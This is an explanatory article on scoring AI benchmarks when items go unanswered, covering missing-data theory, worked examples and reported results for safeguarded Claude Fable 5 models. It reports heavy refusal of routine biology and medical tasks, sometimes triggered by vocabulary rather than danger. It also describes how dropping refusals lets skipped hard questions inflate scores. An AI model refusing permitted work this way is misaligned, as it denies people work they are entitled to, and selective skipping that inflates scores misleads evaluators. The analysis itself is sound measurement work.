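# Estimating capability from benchmark scores when refused or unscored items are missing

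## What happens to a benchmark score when refused items are dropped?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to measure what an AI system can do. The score is usually the share of questions the system got right. That share is easy to compute when every question has an answer, but recent systems leave some questions unanswered. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The model refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 0.4% of the MedQA questions and none of the RareBench cases.

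One common way to handle refused questions is to drop them and compute accuracy on the rest, as *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, does in its main analysis. Another is to mark them wrong. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese healthcare licensing exams, does this so that every model has the same denominator and skipping hard questions can't raise a model's score. The choice can change a score considerably. Fable 5's accuracy on MedQA is 79.7% if refusals count as errors and 96.6% if they are dropped.

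When refusals are rare, the two rules give nearly the same score. But if the change being studied, such as a new training method, also affects which questions get answered, either rule can make the method look much better or much worse than it is, or make a gain look like a loss. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem for decades as missing data, and most of their vocabulary applies to benchmarks.

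### Items, accuracy and effects

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a test item as an individual question or problem in an evaluation. An item can be a multiple-choice question that takes a second or a programming task that takes hours. Accuracy is the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things this proportion might measure: performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions and performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Refusals complicate both measurements because both include questions that a system may refuse to answer.

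Evaluators often want to measure the effect of a change to a system, such as a training method or a scaffold. A scaffold is software that manages a model's calls, tools and context so that the model can act as an agent and carry out tasks with many steps. Here A = 1 denotes the system with the change and A = 0 the system without it. Statisticians call A the treatment and its two values the arms of the comparison, even outside medicine.

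Write Y = 1 if the system's answer to an item is right, or would be right if it answered, and Y = 0 otherwise. Every item then has two outcomes, one in each arm, and the effect of the treatment on that item is the difference between them: +1 if the change turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, 0 if it makes no difference. The average of these differences over all items is the full-answer effect:

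full-answer effect = accuracy at A = 1 − accuracy at A = 0, with every item answered in both arms.

(Models sample their replies, so the same item can come out right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging over repeated runs turns Y into a probability and leaves the definition as it is.)

The definition compares the same items in both arms because different items can differ in difficulty. JMed48k, for example, contains both text-only questions and questions with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.5% on the text-only questions and 79.7% on the image questions, averaged over eleven professions. This gap of about 16 points doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the two sets hold different questions and the image questions may simply be harder. Xun and colleagues therefore ran all 2,579 image questions a second time with the images removed and the text unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro got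 24.9% of them right only with the image and 4.5% right only without it, so the images raised its score on identical items by 24.9 − 4.5 = 20.4 points.

Dropping refused items can make a comparison between two arms misleading without anyone noticing, even if both arms start with the same items. If the system refuses 40 items in one arm and 300 in the other, the two accuracies are calculated on different sets of items. The comparison then has the same defect as comparing accuracy on text questions with accuracy on image questions.

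### How an item ends up without a score

The most visible cause of missing items is refusal, where the model replies by declining the request. Evaluators find refusals by searching for stock phrases or by reading the reason code that the developer's interface returns. The International Network's guide links refusals to safeguards, the technical measures that developers add to keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

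A classifier, a program separate from the model that sorts text into allowed and not allowed, may block a request before the model starts or block the answer afterward. Of the 305 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues logged on the text part of MedXpertQA, a specialist exam, 266 contained no text, which is consistent with a block before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, but the system withheld it as an answer. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish from outside the system whether the classifier that Anthropic describes was responsible. The cause makes little difference to a benchmark score, because the item goes unanswered whether the model declines it or a classifier blocks it. The word "refusal" covers both cases. Some developers also pass a blocked request to a fallback, a second and usually weaker model, so the item gets an answer that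 did not come from the system under test.

In abstention, by contrast, the model declines because it is unsure of the answer, whatever the topic. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) gives models an explicit way to leave a factual question unanswered and sorts replies into correct, incorrect and refused. JMed48k contains a natural example, in which GPT-5 mini left 20.3% of the image questions blank after the images were removed, typically with a note in Japanese that the figure was missing. Such a blank is strong evidence about whether the answer would have been right, whereas a block triggered by the word "virus" may be unrelated to it.

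Results can also be missing for reasons unrelated to caution. JMed48k's scoring rules list server errors, timeouts, malformed output files and results lost from both the run and its backups. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately models assess their own abilities, was missing 28.02% of results because of interface failures in parts of one experiment. In other cases, the model answers but the scoring program cannot read the answer. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments, could not extract a "yes" or "no" from 5,965 of its 84,088 replies (7.09%).

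Finally, an answer may be readable but still lack a grade. Many open-ended tasks need a person to score them, and people skip some items. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where users rate only some of their exchanges with a system. A second language model often does the grading instead, and it can refuse too. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) log a grader's refusals separately from its unreadable verdicts because they consider them "different facts about a judge", even though both leave the answer ungraded.

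In the final table, all these causes look the same. Each gives R = 0, where R is 1 if the item has an answer and a score, and 0 otherwise. Only the logs show the cause, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to read transcripts for formatting errors and subtle refusals, and to record whether safeguards were on during the test.

### Three kinds of missing data

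Whether the missing scores do any harm depends on how R is related to Y. The standard treatment goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Until then, according to Mohan and Pearl (2019) in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, analysts commonly assumed that values went missing by pure chance. Rubin showed that a weaker condition, which he named "missing at random", is enough for many purposes. Textbooks now credit him with classifying missing data into three categories, which Mohan and Pearl illustrate with a school survey of age, gender and obesity.

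*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, in Stef van Buuren's textbook, defines data as missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability of being missing is the same for all cases. In the school survey, this would happen if some students accidentally lost their questionnaires. On a benchmark, a faulty server might lose 3% of all calls, regardless of the item, the arm or the quality of the answer. R is then independent of A, Y and X, where X is the item's recorded features, such as its topic. Dropping the lost items is safe in this case because the remaining items are a fair sample, although having fewer of them widens the margin of error.

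Several recent studies found that technical failures are not always missing completely at random (MCAR). *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) asked language models for housing recommendations and varied what the prompt revealed about the client. Overall, 209 of 6,840 calls (3.1%) returned unreadable responses. For one model, the rate was 4.74% when the prompt was neutral and 2.37% when it contained one of the test names, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). In *AMEL*, the unreadable share was 9.71% in the baseline condition and between 6.29% and 7.38% in the other three. *MIRROR* tested whether its failures were related to features such as the model, the domain and the difficulty of the item, and rejected MCAR. Differences of a few points in the failure rate cannot move a score very far, but they show that parsing errors, like refusals, may depend on the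 treatment.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if, among cases that match on things the evaluator knows for every case, whether a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. In the school survey, rebellious teenagers decline to give their weight, but the school has their ages on record, and among students of the same age, answering is unrelated to weight. On a benchmark, a classifier might block many biology items, and more of them in one arm than in the other. The evaluator knows every item's topic and arm. If blocking depends on nothing else related to whether the system would answer correctly, then among biology items in the same arm, the classifier blocks those the system would get right as often as those it would get wrong. In symbols, R is independent of Y given A and X.

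The missing-at-random (MAR) condition for a treatment effect includes the treatment. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to causal inference with imperfect data, states that MAR holds when a subject with a missing outcome could stand in for one with a recorded outcome who has the same treatment and recorded features. The guide adds that an analyst has to consider the missing outcomes and the treatment together, because the treatment may be one reason outcomes are missing.

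Zeng and colleagues' version of the assumption also requires the answer probability, the chance that an item is answered and scored, to be above zero for items with any given set of features. Otherwise, no scored items of that kind can stand in for the missing ones. Fable 5 comes close to this limit on RareBench, where Okonkwo and colleagues could score 6 of 1,122 responses. Even if the refusals were unrelated to whether the answers would have been right, six responses provide very little evidence about the other 1,116.

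The name "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many readers, since the gaps may follow a strong pattern. Definitions also vary. Mohan and Pearl define MAR as independence between variables, which is the version above, while Rubin's original definition concerns particular events. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, distinguish a condition on the dataset at hand from a stricter one on the process that produced it, which they call missing always at random. These differences matter little for benchmark work since, as Mohan and Pearl remark, scientific knowledge rarely supports the condition on events without also supporting the one on variables.

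All other missing data are missing not at random (MNAR). Whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among cases with the same recorded data. Obese students may be too embarrassed to report their weight, so the survey loses the values that matter most. The same thing happens on a benchmark when a model abstains on items it would get wrong. If two biology items in the same arm have the same recorded features, the model answers the one it can solve and leaves the other blank, so accuracy on the answered items overstates accuracy on the topic as a whole.

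An evaluator who has only the scored items usually cannot tell MAR from MNAR, because distinguishing them requires the missing answers. The evaluator has to rely at least partly on knowledge of how the items came to be missing. Rubin wrote in 1976 that the "practising statistician should explicitly consider the process that causes missing data", and noted that models of such processes had received little attention. Mohan and Pearl draw the process as a causal diagram, which an analyst can use to identify the category of missingness.

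### A worked example

The following example is invented, with round numbers that are easy to check. A developer has a new training method and a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which 600 are general and 400 are about biology. The trained system is A = 1 and the untrained one is A = 0. If both systems answered everything, the results would be these:

| Topic | Items | Right at A = 0 | Right at A = 1 |
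|---|---|---|---|
| General | 600 | 480 (80%) | 510 (85%) |
| Biology | 400 | 200 (50%) | 240 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 750 (75%) |

The method helps on both topics, and the full-answer effect is 75 − 68 = +7 points.

The method also makes the system far more likely to refuse biology items. Both systems answer all 600 general items. Of the 400 biology items, the untrained system answers 360 and the trained one answers 100, so the probability of answering a biology item falls from 90% to 25%.

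In Case A, refusal depends only on the topic and the arm. The answered biology items are therefore a fair sample of all biology items in their arm, and accuracy on them is the same as it would have been on all 400. That accuracy is 50% at A = 0 (180 right out of 360) and 60% at A = 1 (60 right out of 100). Because topic and arm are both recorded, these data are missing at random (MAR).

Suppose the evaluator drops the refusals. The scores become:

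- A = 0: (480 + 180) / (600 + 360) = 660 / 960 = 68.75%
- A = 1: (510 + 60) / (600 + 100) = 570 / 700 = 81.4%

The apparent effect is +12.7 points, almost twice the true one. Every answer was scored correctly, and the comparison within each topic is still correct, but the two systems answered different mixes of questions. Biology makes up 40% of the benchmark, 37.5% of the items that the untrained system answered (360 of 960) and only 14.3% of those that the trained system answered (100 of 700). The trained system was therefore scored on an easier set of questions. With the same mix as the untrained system, it would have scored 0.625 × 85 + 0.375 × 60 = 75.6%, a gain of 6.9 points. The remaining 5.8 points come from refusing hard questions.

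Suppose instead that the evaluator marks the refusals wrong. Both denominators go back to 1,000:

- A = 0: 660 / 1,000 = 66%
- A = 1: 570 / 1,000 = 57%

This rule keeps the list of items the same in both arms, but it treats every refused item as one the system could not have solved. The untrained system refused 40 biology items and would have got 20 of them right, so its score drops by 2 points. The trained system refused 300 and would have got 180 right, so its score drops by 18 points. The true gain of 7 points therefore appears as a loss of 9 (7 − 18 + 2 = −9).

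The same run can therefore be reported as a gain of 12.7 points or a loss of 9, and neither is close to the 7-point improvement in accuracy. Dropping refusals favored the more cautious system here because the topic it refused was the hard one, but this is not a general rule. Suppose the untrained system answers everything and scores 68%, while the trained system answers all 400 biology items but only 100 of the 600 general ones, again refusing without regard to whether it would be right. Its score on the answered items is (85 + 240) / 500 = 65%. With refusals dropped, the method would appear to lower accuracy by 3 points, though it still improves it by 7.

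Case B differs from Case A only in which biology items the trained system answers. It still answers 100 and refuses 300, but it now answers items it is more likely to get right. It gets 80 of the 100 right and would have got only 160 of the 300 refused items right. Its true accuracy is still (80 + 160) / 400 = 60%.

In Case A, the trained system answers a quarter of the biology items it would get right (60 of 240) and a quarter of those it would get wrong (40 of 160). In Case B, it answers a third of the items it would get right (80 of 240) but only an eighth of those it would get wrong (20 of 160). Topic and arm no longer account for the refusals, because refusal also depends on whether the system would get the item right, so the data are MNAR. The evaluator can't see how many of the 400 items the system would get right or wrong. The results file for biology at A = 1 contains only 80 right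 answers, 20 wrong ones and 300 blanks.

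## What does each way of scoring a refusal measure?

In Case A of the worked example, the true gain was 7 points. Dropping the refusals gave a gain of 12.7 points, and marking them wrong gave a loss of 9. Both results are arithmetically correct, but the two rules estimate different quantities, which statisticians call estimands. The loss of 9 points correctly measures how many fewer right answers a user gets from the trained system. The gain of 12.7 points is harder to defend because it isn't the effect of the training method on any set of items.

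### The full-answer effect and the as-deployed effect

Exact definitions need symbols that show the arm. Y(1) and Y(0) are an item's values of Y with and without the training method, R(1) and R(0) are its values of R, and S(1) and S(0) are the scores that the evaluator records. Then:

full-answer effect = average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all items

as-deployed effect = average of S(1) − S(0) over all items

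Both averages cover all items and differ only in how they treat refusals. If a refusal scores zero, the trained system gets a point only when it answers correctly, so S(1) = R(1) × Y(1). Its recorded score falls short of its full-answer accuracy by the share of items it refused but would have got right. In Case A, these shortfalls account for the whole difference between +7 and −9.

A developer testing whether a training method taught the model any biology needs the full-answer effect. A hospital deciding whether to switch to the new model needs the as-deployed effect, because an answer the model could have given but didn't is of no use to a doctor. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes evaluators making this choice when they tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some wanted a "pure" evaluation of the model's capabilities, and others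 wanted a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. According to the article, a score taken without the safeguards describes a system the public can't use, while a score taken with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts its classifiers.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its release and later brought it back with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two versions on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part that involves debugging from production-style telemetry, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on the integration part. On a separate benchmark of agent tasks, it fell from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor attributes the lost points to the safeguards. If so, the 19.3-point drop in debugging measures how the safeguards affected the model as deployed, and is little evidence about whether the underlying model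 became worse at debugging.

### Marking refusals wrong

Scoring refusals as zero measures the as-deployed effect for a system with no fallback. The main argument for this rule, and for JMed48k's fixed denominator, is that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. Xun and colleagues give zero for refusals, unreadable answers, technical errors and missing outputs, because they think a licensing exam measures whether answers are correct.

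In the worked example, if the untrained system refused all 400 biology items, its accuracy on the remaining 600 would be 80%, up from 68%, although it had learned nothing. With a fixed denominator, its score would fall to 48%. But a fixed denominator encourages guessing. A wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal, so a model that is unsure always does at least as well by guessing.

The rule also scores every refusal the same as a wrong answer, even when the evaluator doesn't consider them equivalent. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle risk over long tasks, counts refusals as failures by default. But refusing is the safe thing to do in two of its categories, so it also provides a second set of scores that counts refusals in those categories as passes. The right score for a refusal depends on what the benchmark is for, so no statistical method can determine it.

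A refusal partway through an agent task doesn't always end the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates security agents on two benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it counts refused runs as failures and reports the refusal rate alongside the score. On BOTS v1, a run that contains a refusal can still earn points because a later attempt may succeed. For tasks like these, R should record whether the system eventually produced a scorable answer, because a count of refusal messages would include tasks the system went on to solve.

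### Letting a fallback answer

With a fallback, the recorded score is S(1) = R(1) × Y(1) + (1 − R(1)) × F, where F is 1 if the fallback gets the item right. The as-deployed effect then describes a pair of models. This is the natural choice if users get the same pair, which depends on how they reach the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps automatically passed flagged requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they turned the fallback on. This may explain why Okonkwo and colleagues, who used that interface, found no sign of a fallback in their 1,945 refused items.

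Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 with the fallback on. The model ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a blended score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 handled part of about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. The fallback rate varied by benchmark and was only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work tasks. Working out how much of the 64.9 belongs to Fable 5 would require scores with and without the fallback for each benchmark.

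The evaluation company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 both ways. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the results when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures instead. The company's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

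The 37.6-point difference between the two GPQA Diamond scores comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and the fallback got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the benchmark. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it got 55.56% right itself. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore at least 55.56 / (100 − 37.6), or 89%. Refusals account for far more of the fall to 94th place than wrong answers do, although we can't tell from the scores how Fable 5 would have done on the questions it refused.

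Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks by which model had worked on them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 | 17.6% | not given | not given |
| Combined | 22.0% | 24.0% | not given |

Opus 4.8's lower pass rate on the tasks it took over could mean that these tasks were harder, that Opus 4.8 is weaker, or both. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over about 15% of the tasks, but the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The 15% and 35% figures probably count different things, and it's hard to tell what the combined rate averages over without the task-level results.

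For anyone interested in capability, the strongest argument against the fallback rule is that it shrinks the measured effect of a new training method. Suppose that in Case A a fallback gets half of the refused biology items right, the same rate as the untrained system. The untrained system then scores 68% (480 + 180 + 20 right) and the trained system 72% (510 + 60 + 150). The apparent gain is 4 points instead of 7 because the fallback answered the 300 biology items that the trained system refused.

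### Dropping refusals

Many evaluators drop refusals because a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks an ability. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, computes its pass rate only over runs that return a valid decision and reports refusal rates separately over all attempts. For a single system, accuracy on the answered items shows how often an answer is right when the system gives one, which is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust its answers.

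Trouble starts when an evaluator subtracts one such accuracy from another. The result is:

accuracy at A = 1 on items where R(1) = 1, minus accuracy at A = 0 on items where R(0) = 1.

If the treatment changes which items get answered, these are two different sets, as they were in Case A. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the same problem for models that grade other models' work. Rewording a prompt can change whether a grader answers at all, so keeping only the answered items is "selection on a post-treatment variable", which means choosing items by something the treatment affected. One grader declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none of the same prompts. The study therefore reports worst-case bounds next to the estimate from answered items.

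The same problem affects the comparison between models in Okonkwo and colleagues' study. On MedQA, Fable 5 goes from last of four models to first once they drop its refusals, with 96.6% against 96.0% for GPT-5. But the 96.6% covers the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered, while the 96.0% covers all 1,273. A fair comparison would use GPT-5's accuracy on the same 1,051 questions. The study doesn't give that number, though its counts narrow it down:

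- GPT-5 got 51 of the 1,273 questions wrong.
- Fable 5 failed to get 258 right: it refused 222 and answered 36 incorrectly.
- All three other models got 215 of those 258 right, so GPT-5 can have missed at most 43 of the questions that Fable 5 refused.
- Between 8 and 51 of GPT-5's errors were therefore on the questions that Fable 5 answered.

GPT-5's accuracy on those 1,051 questions was therefore between 95.1% and 99.2%, a range that includes Fable 5's 96.6%. Okonkwo and colleagues are right that refusals explain most of Fable 5's apparent decline on MedQA, since most of the questions it missed were easy for the other models. But their counts don't show that Fable 5 was more accurate than GPT-5 on the questions both answered.

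### Comparing only the items answered in both arms

The remedy suggested by the MedQA case is to compare the two systems only on items that both answered. Medical statisticians have studied this comparison at length because patients sometimes die before doctors can measure the outcome of a trial. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed sorting patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, an approach called principal stratification. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates it with an invented trial of a drug, in which the outcome is quality of life two years later. The patients fall into four groups, or principal strata:

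| Patients | Share | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Would live only with the drug | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Would live only without the drug | 20% | dead | 800 |
| Would die either way | 20% | dead | dead |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also improves quality of life by 200 points among patients who would live with or without it, the only group where the comparison makes sense. But if an analyst drops the patients who died, the drug seems to reduce quality of life by 50 points. Survivors who took it average 700, because two thirds of them are frail patients whom it kept alive, while survivors who didn't take it average 750.

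Rubin also rejects scoring death as zero. If the four groups were the same size, that rule would give an average effect of (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0. He says this "conflates facts with value judgments", because it assumes a rate of exchange between poor health and death. Marking refusals as wrong involves a similar judgment about how a refusal compares with an error.

The analogy with death is limited. Rubin holds that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined, so there is no missing value to estimate, but a refused item usually has an answer that the system would have given. Some replies in Okonkwo and colleagues' logs contained clinical reasoning before the block, and Fable 5 is the safeguarded version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. The full-answer effect can therefore be a sensible target on a benchmark, even though its counterpart in Rubin's trial is not.

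In a trial, nobody can list the patients who would survive under either treatment, since each patient gets only one. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, a guide for trials of internet-based therapy, describes the same problem for patients who would complete both treatments, and concludes that analysts need untestable assumptions to identify them. A common assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never causes a death. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes this assumption in a study of telecare for older people. Under this assumption, anyone who survives without telecare would also have survived with it, but the survivors with telecare include both people who would have survived without it and people who would have died.

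On a benchmark, an evaluator can run every item in both arms and read the group off the results. The counterpart of monotonicity would be that the training method only adds refusals, so that the untrained system answers everything the trained one answers. An evaluator can check this by comparing two columns of a spreadsheet. Suppose it holds in Case A, so that the untrained system also answered the 100 biology items that the trained system answered. The 1,000 items then divide as follows, with asterisks marking numbers that the evaluator can't see:

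| Items | Number | Right at A = 0 | Right at A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in both arms | 700 | 530 | 570 |
| Answered only at A = 0 | 260 | 130 | 156* |
| Answered only at A = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered in neither | 40 | 20* | 24* |

On the 700 jointly answered items, accuracy rises from 75.7% to 81.4%, a gain of 5.7 points. This is a real effect of the training method on a known list of items. It is smaller than the full-answer effect of 7 points because biology, where the method helps most, makes up only a seventh of these items but two fifths of the benchmark.

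Refusals may also vary between runs of the same item, as *BioSecBench-Refusal* found. Each system then has some probability of answering each item, which an evaluator can estimate by repeating the runs. Because the two systems run separately, a chance refusal by one can't influence the other, so the probability that both answer an item is the product of their individual probabilities. An item that the untrained system answers in 9 runs out of 10 and the trained system in 5 out of 10 has a 45% chance of being answered by both. Weighting each item's difference in accuracy by this probability gives the effect on the jointly answered set. If refusals in Case A were independent in this way, the untrained system would also have answered about 90 of the 100 biology items that the trained system answered, and the effect would still round to 5.7 points.

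The method assumes that refusals are random from run to run. If a model tends to refuse on runs where its reasoning has gone wrong, its accuracy on the runs it completes will be too high, even for a single item.

Tessl, a software company, used the jointly answered set to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on everyday agent tasks. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If Fable 5 scored zero on those and Opus 4.8 again averaged 92.0, Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks would fall to 90.3, while Opus 4.8's would stay at 92.0. Fable 5 would then be slightly worse for a customer who needs all 943 tasks done, despite its slight lead on the tasks both models completed.

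Some statisticians object to effects on principal strata altogether. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that such an effect applies to an unknown part of the population, which may be very small or may not exist, and that estimating it requires assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. Most of this objection doesn't apply to a benchmark, because evaluators can publish the list of shared items for anyone to inspect. But the shared set can still be very small. On RareBench it could contain at most 6 of the 1,122 cases, because Okonkwo and colleagues could score Fable 5 on only those 6. Even a large shared set provides no direct evidence about the refused items, which may matter most if the benchmark is meant to measure dangerous knowledge.

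### The rules applied to the same results

For Case A, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A = 0 | A = 1 | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item answered | 68% | 75% | +7 | Full-answer effect |
| Refusals marked wrong | 66% | 57% | −9 | As-deployed effect, no fallback |
| Fallback answers | 68% | 72% | +4 | As-deployed effect, with fallback |
| Refusals dropped | 68.75% | 81.4% | +12.7 | No effect on a single set of items |
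| Answered in both arms | 75.7% | 81.4% | +5.7 | Effect on the 700 shared items |

Real results can be just as far apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis again tested the model with a fallback, which produced about 4% of the output text across its index. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports much heavier use of fallbacks on the SRE Bench benchmark (the initials usually stand for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping software services running). Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 was used on 195 of the 262 tasks (74.43%). The score was 22.90% with the fallbacks and 10.69% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures.

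These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 passes out of 262. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed without help. If Vals AI had dropped the assisted tasks, the score would have been 28 / 67 = 41.8%, which the company did not publish but which follows from its counts. The same run could be scored at 10.7%, 22.9% or 41.8%.

The 41.8% would be a fair estimate of Fable 5.1's ability on the whole benchmark only if the 67 unassisted tasks were like the 195 assisted ones. The pass rate on the assisted tasks was 16.4% (32 of 195), which gives some reason to doubt that they were. The lower rate could be due to a weaker fallback, but the tasks could also have been harder, in which case Fable 5.1 would have scored below 41.8% on them too. The 16.4% can't be attributed entirely to the Opus models either, because Fable 5.1 may have done much of the work on a task before a safeguard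 flagged one of its messages. Counting every assisted task as a failure may therefore leave out work that Fable 5.1 did correctly.

The choice of rule matters less when refusals are rarer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 needed a fallback on 23 of 267 tasks. Vals AI reports 85.02% with the fallback and 79.03% when those 23 tasks count as failures. Dropping them would give 211 / 244 = 86.5%. The three scores span 7.5 points, compared with 31 on SRE Bench. Many training methods have effects no larger than 7.5 points, so the choice of rule could still hide a real effect or create the appearance of one.

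## What decides which items go unanswered?

Cases A and B in the worked example had the same number of refusals and the same full-answer effect. They differed only in why the trained system answered some biology items and refused others. An evaluator who wants the full-answer effect therefore needs evidence about what causes refusals.

In a causal diagram, the arrow X → R means that a recorded feature of an item, such as its topic, affects whether the item gets an answer, and A → R means that the treatment does. In Case A these were the only arrows into R. In Case B, refusal also depended on whether the system would get the item right, or on something closely tied to that, such as the model's confidence. A gap between refusal rates on different items is weak evidence for any particular arrow, because the items may differ in several ways. Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed gives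 much stronger evidence.

### The topic of the item

LatchBio, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents on biological research tasks, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its full set of benchmarks and published the results the day the model was released. The results cover 10,552 attempts at tasks. The model refused nearly every task about pathogens, including tasks on antimicrobial resistance and on how viruses adapt to their hosts. It never refused a task about model organisms, such as a question about zebrafish chromatin. On TxBench-PP, which covers the preclinical pharmacology of small molecules, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to compare the abilities of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 because there were so few answers and the two models attempted problems of different difficulty.

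These results support X → R, but they also show that "biology" is too coarse a label for X. Refusal rates were close to 0% for tasks about zebrafish and close to 100% for tasks about viral escape, though both are biology. Within genomics, Fable 5.1 refused to assess how genetic variants influence a patient's response to drugs, but did not refuse to count the differences between a genome and a reference. If interpreting variants is also harder than counting them, an evaluator who has recorded only "genomics" has data that are missing not at random (MNAR), because the unrecorded type of task affects both refusal and accuracy. Recording the type of task could make the data missing at random (MAR).

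Pathogen tasks and zebrafish tasks may differ in more than their subject, such as in the files they come with or the number of steps they require. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, controls for such differences by using matched triples of prompts that share the same task framing and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class. If a model answers one prompt in a triple and refuses another, the target or its risk class is the likely reason.

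Whether a model refuses a task may depend more on the task's vocabulary than on its danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* contains 61 routine tasks from published research, many with words like "pathogen" in the prompt, and 46 invented tasks that hide a real hazard in an attached file. Most of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (r = 0.91), and *BioSecBench-Refusal* attributes this correlation to the surface text of the prompts. This should help an evaluator, who can record the vocabulary of every prompt as features, including the refused ones.

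In Case A, refusals fell on the hardest topic, but this isn't always so. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold on 111 tasks about the biological function of viruses, bacteria and toxins. Transmissibility was the easiest of the named topics, with a pass rate of 64.9% on the attempts that agents did not refuse. Counting refusals as failures lowered that rate to 38.1%. The pass rate on virulence and toxicity, the hardest named topic, fell only from 27.9% to 24.8%. These figures suggest that agents refused roughly 40% of attempts on the easiest topic and 10% on the hardest. Dropping refusals would therefore make the benchmark look harder than it is.

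### The scaffold

LatchBio also ran Fable 5.1 in two scaffolds, Claude Code (Anthropic's own coding agent) and Pi. Refusal rates differed most on SpatialBench-Verified, a version of SpatialBench, which originally had 146 problems from practical work with spatial biology data (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Because the model and the benchmark were the same, this is strong evidence for A → R when the treatment is a scaffold.

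With Opus 5 the order was reversed, and Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A scaffold's effect on refusals therefore depends on the model. An evaluator can't estimate answer probabilities for one model and reuse them for another, even with the same tasks and scaffolds.

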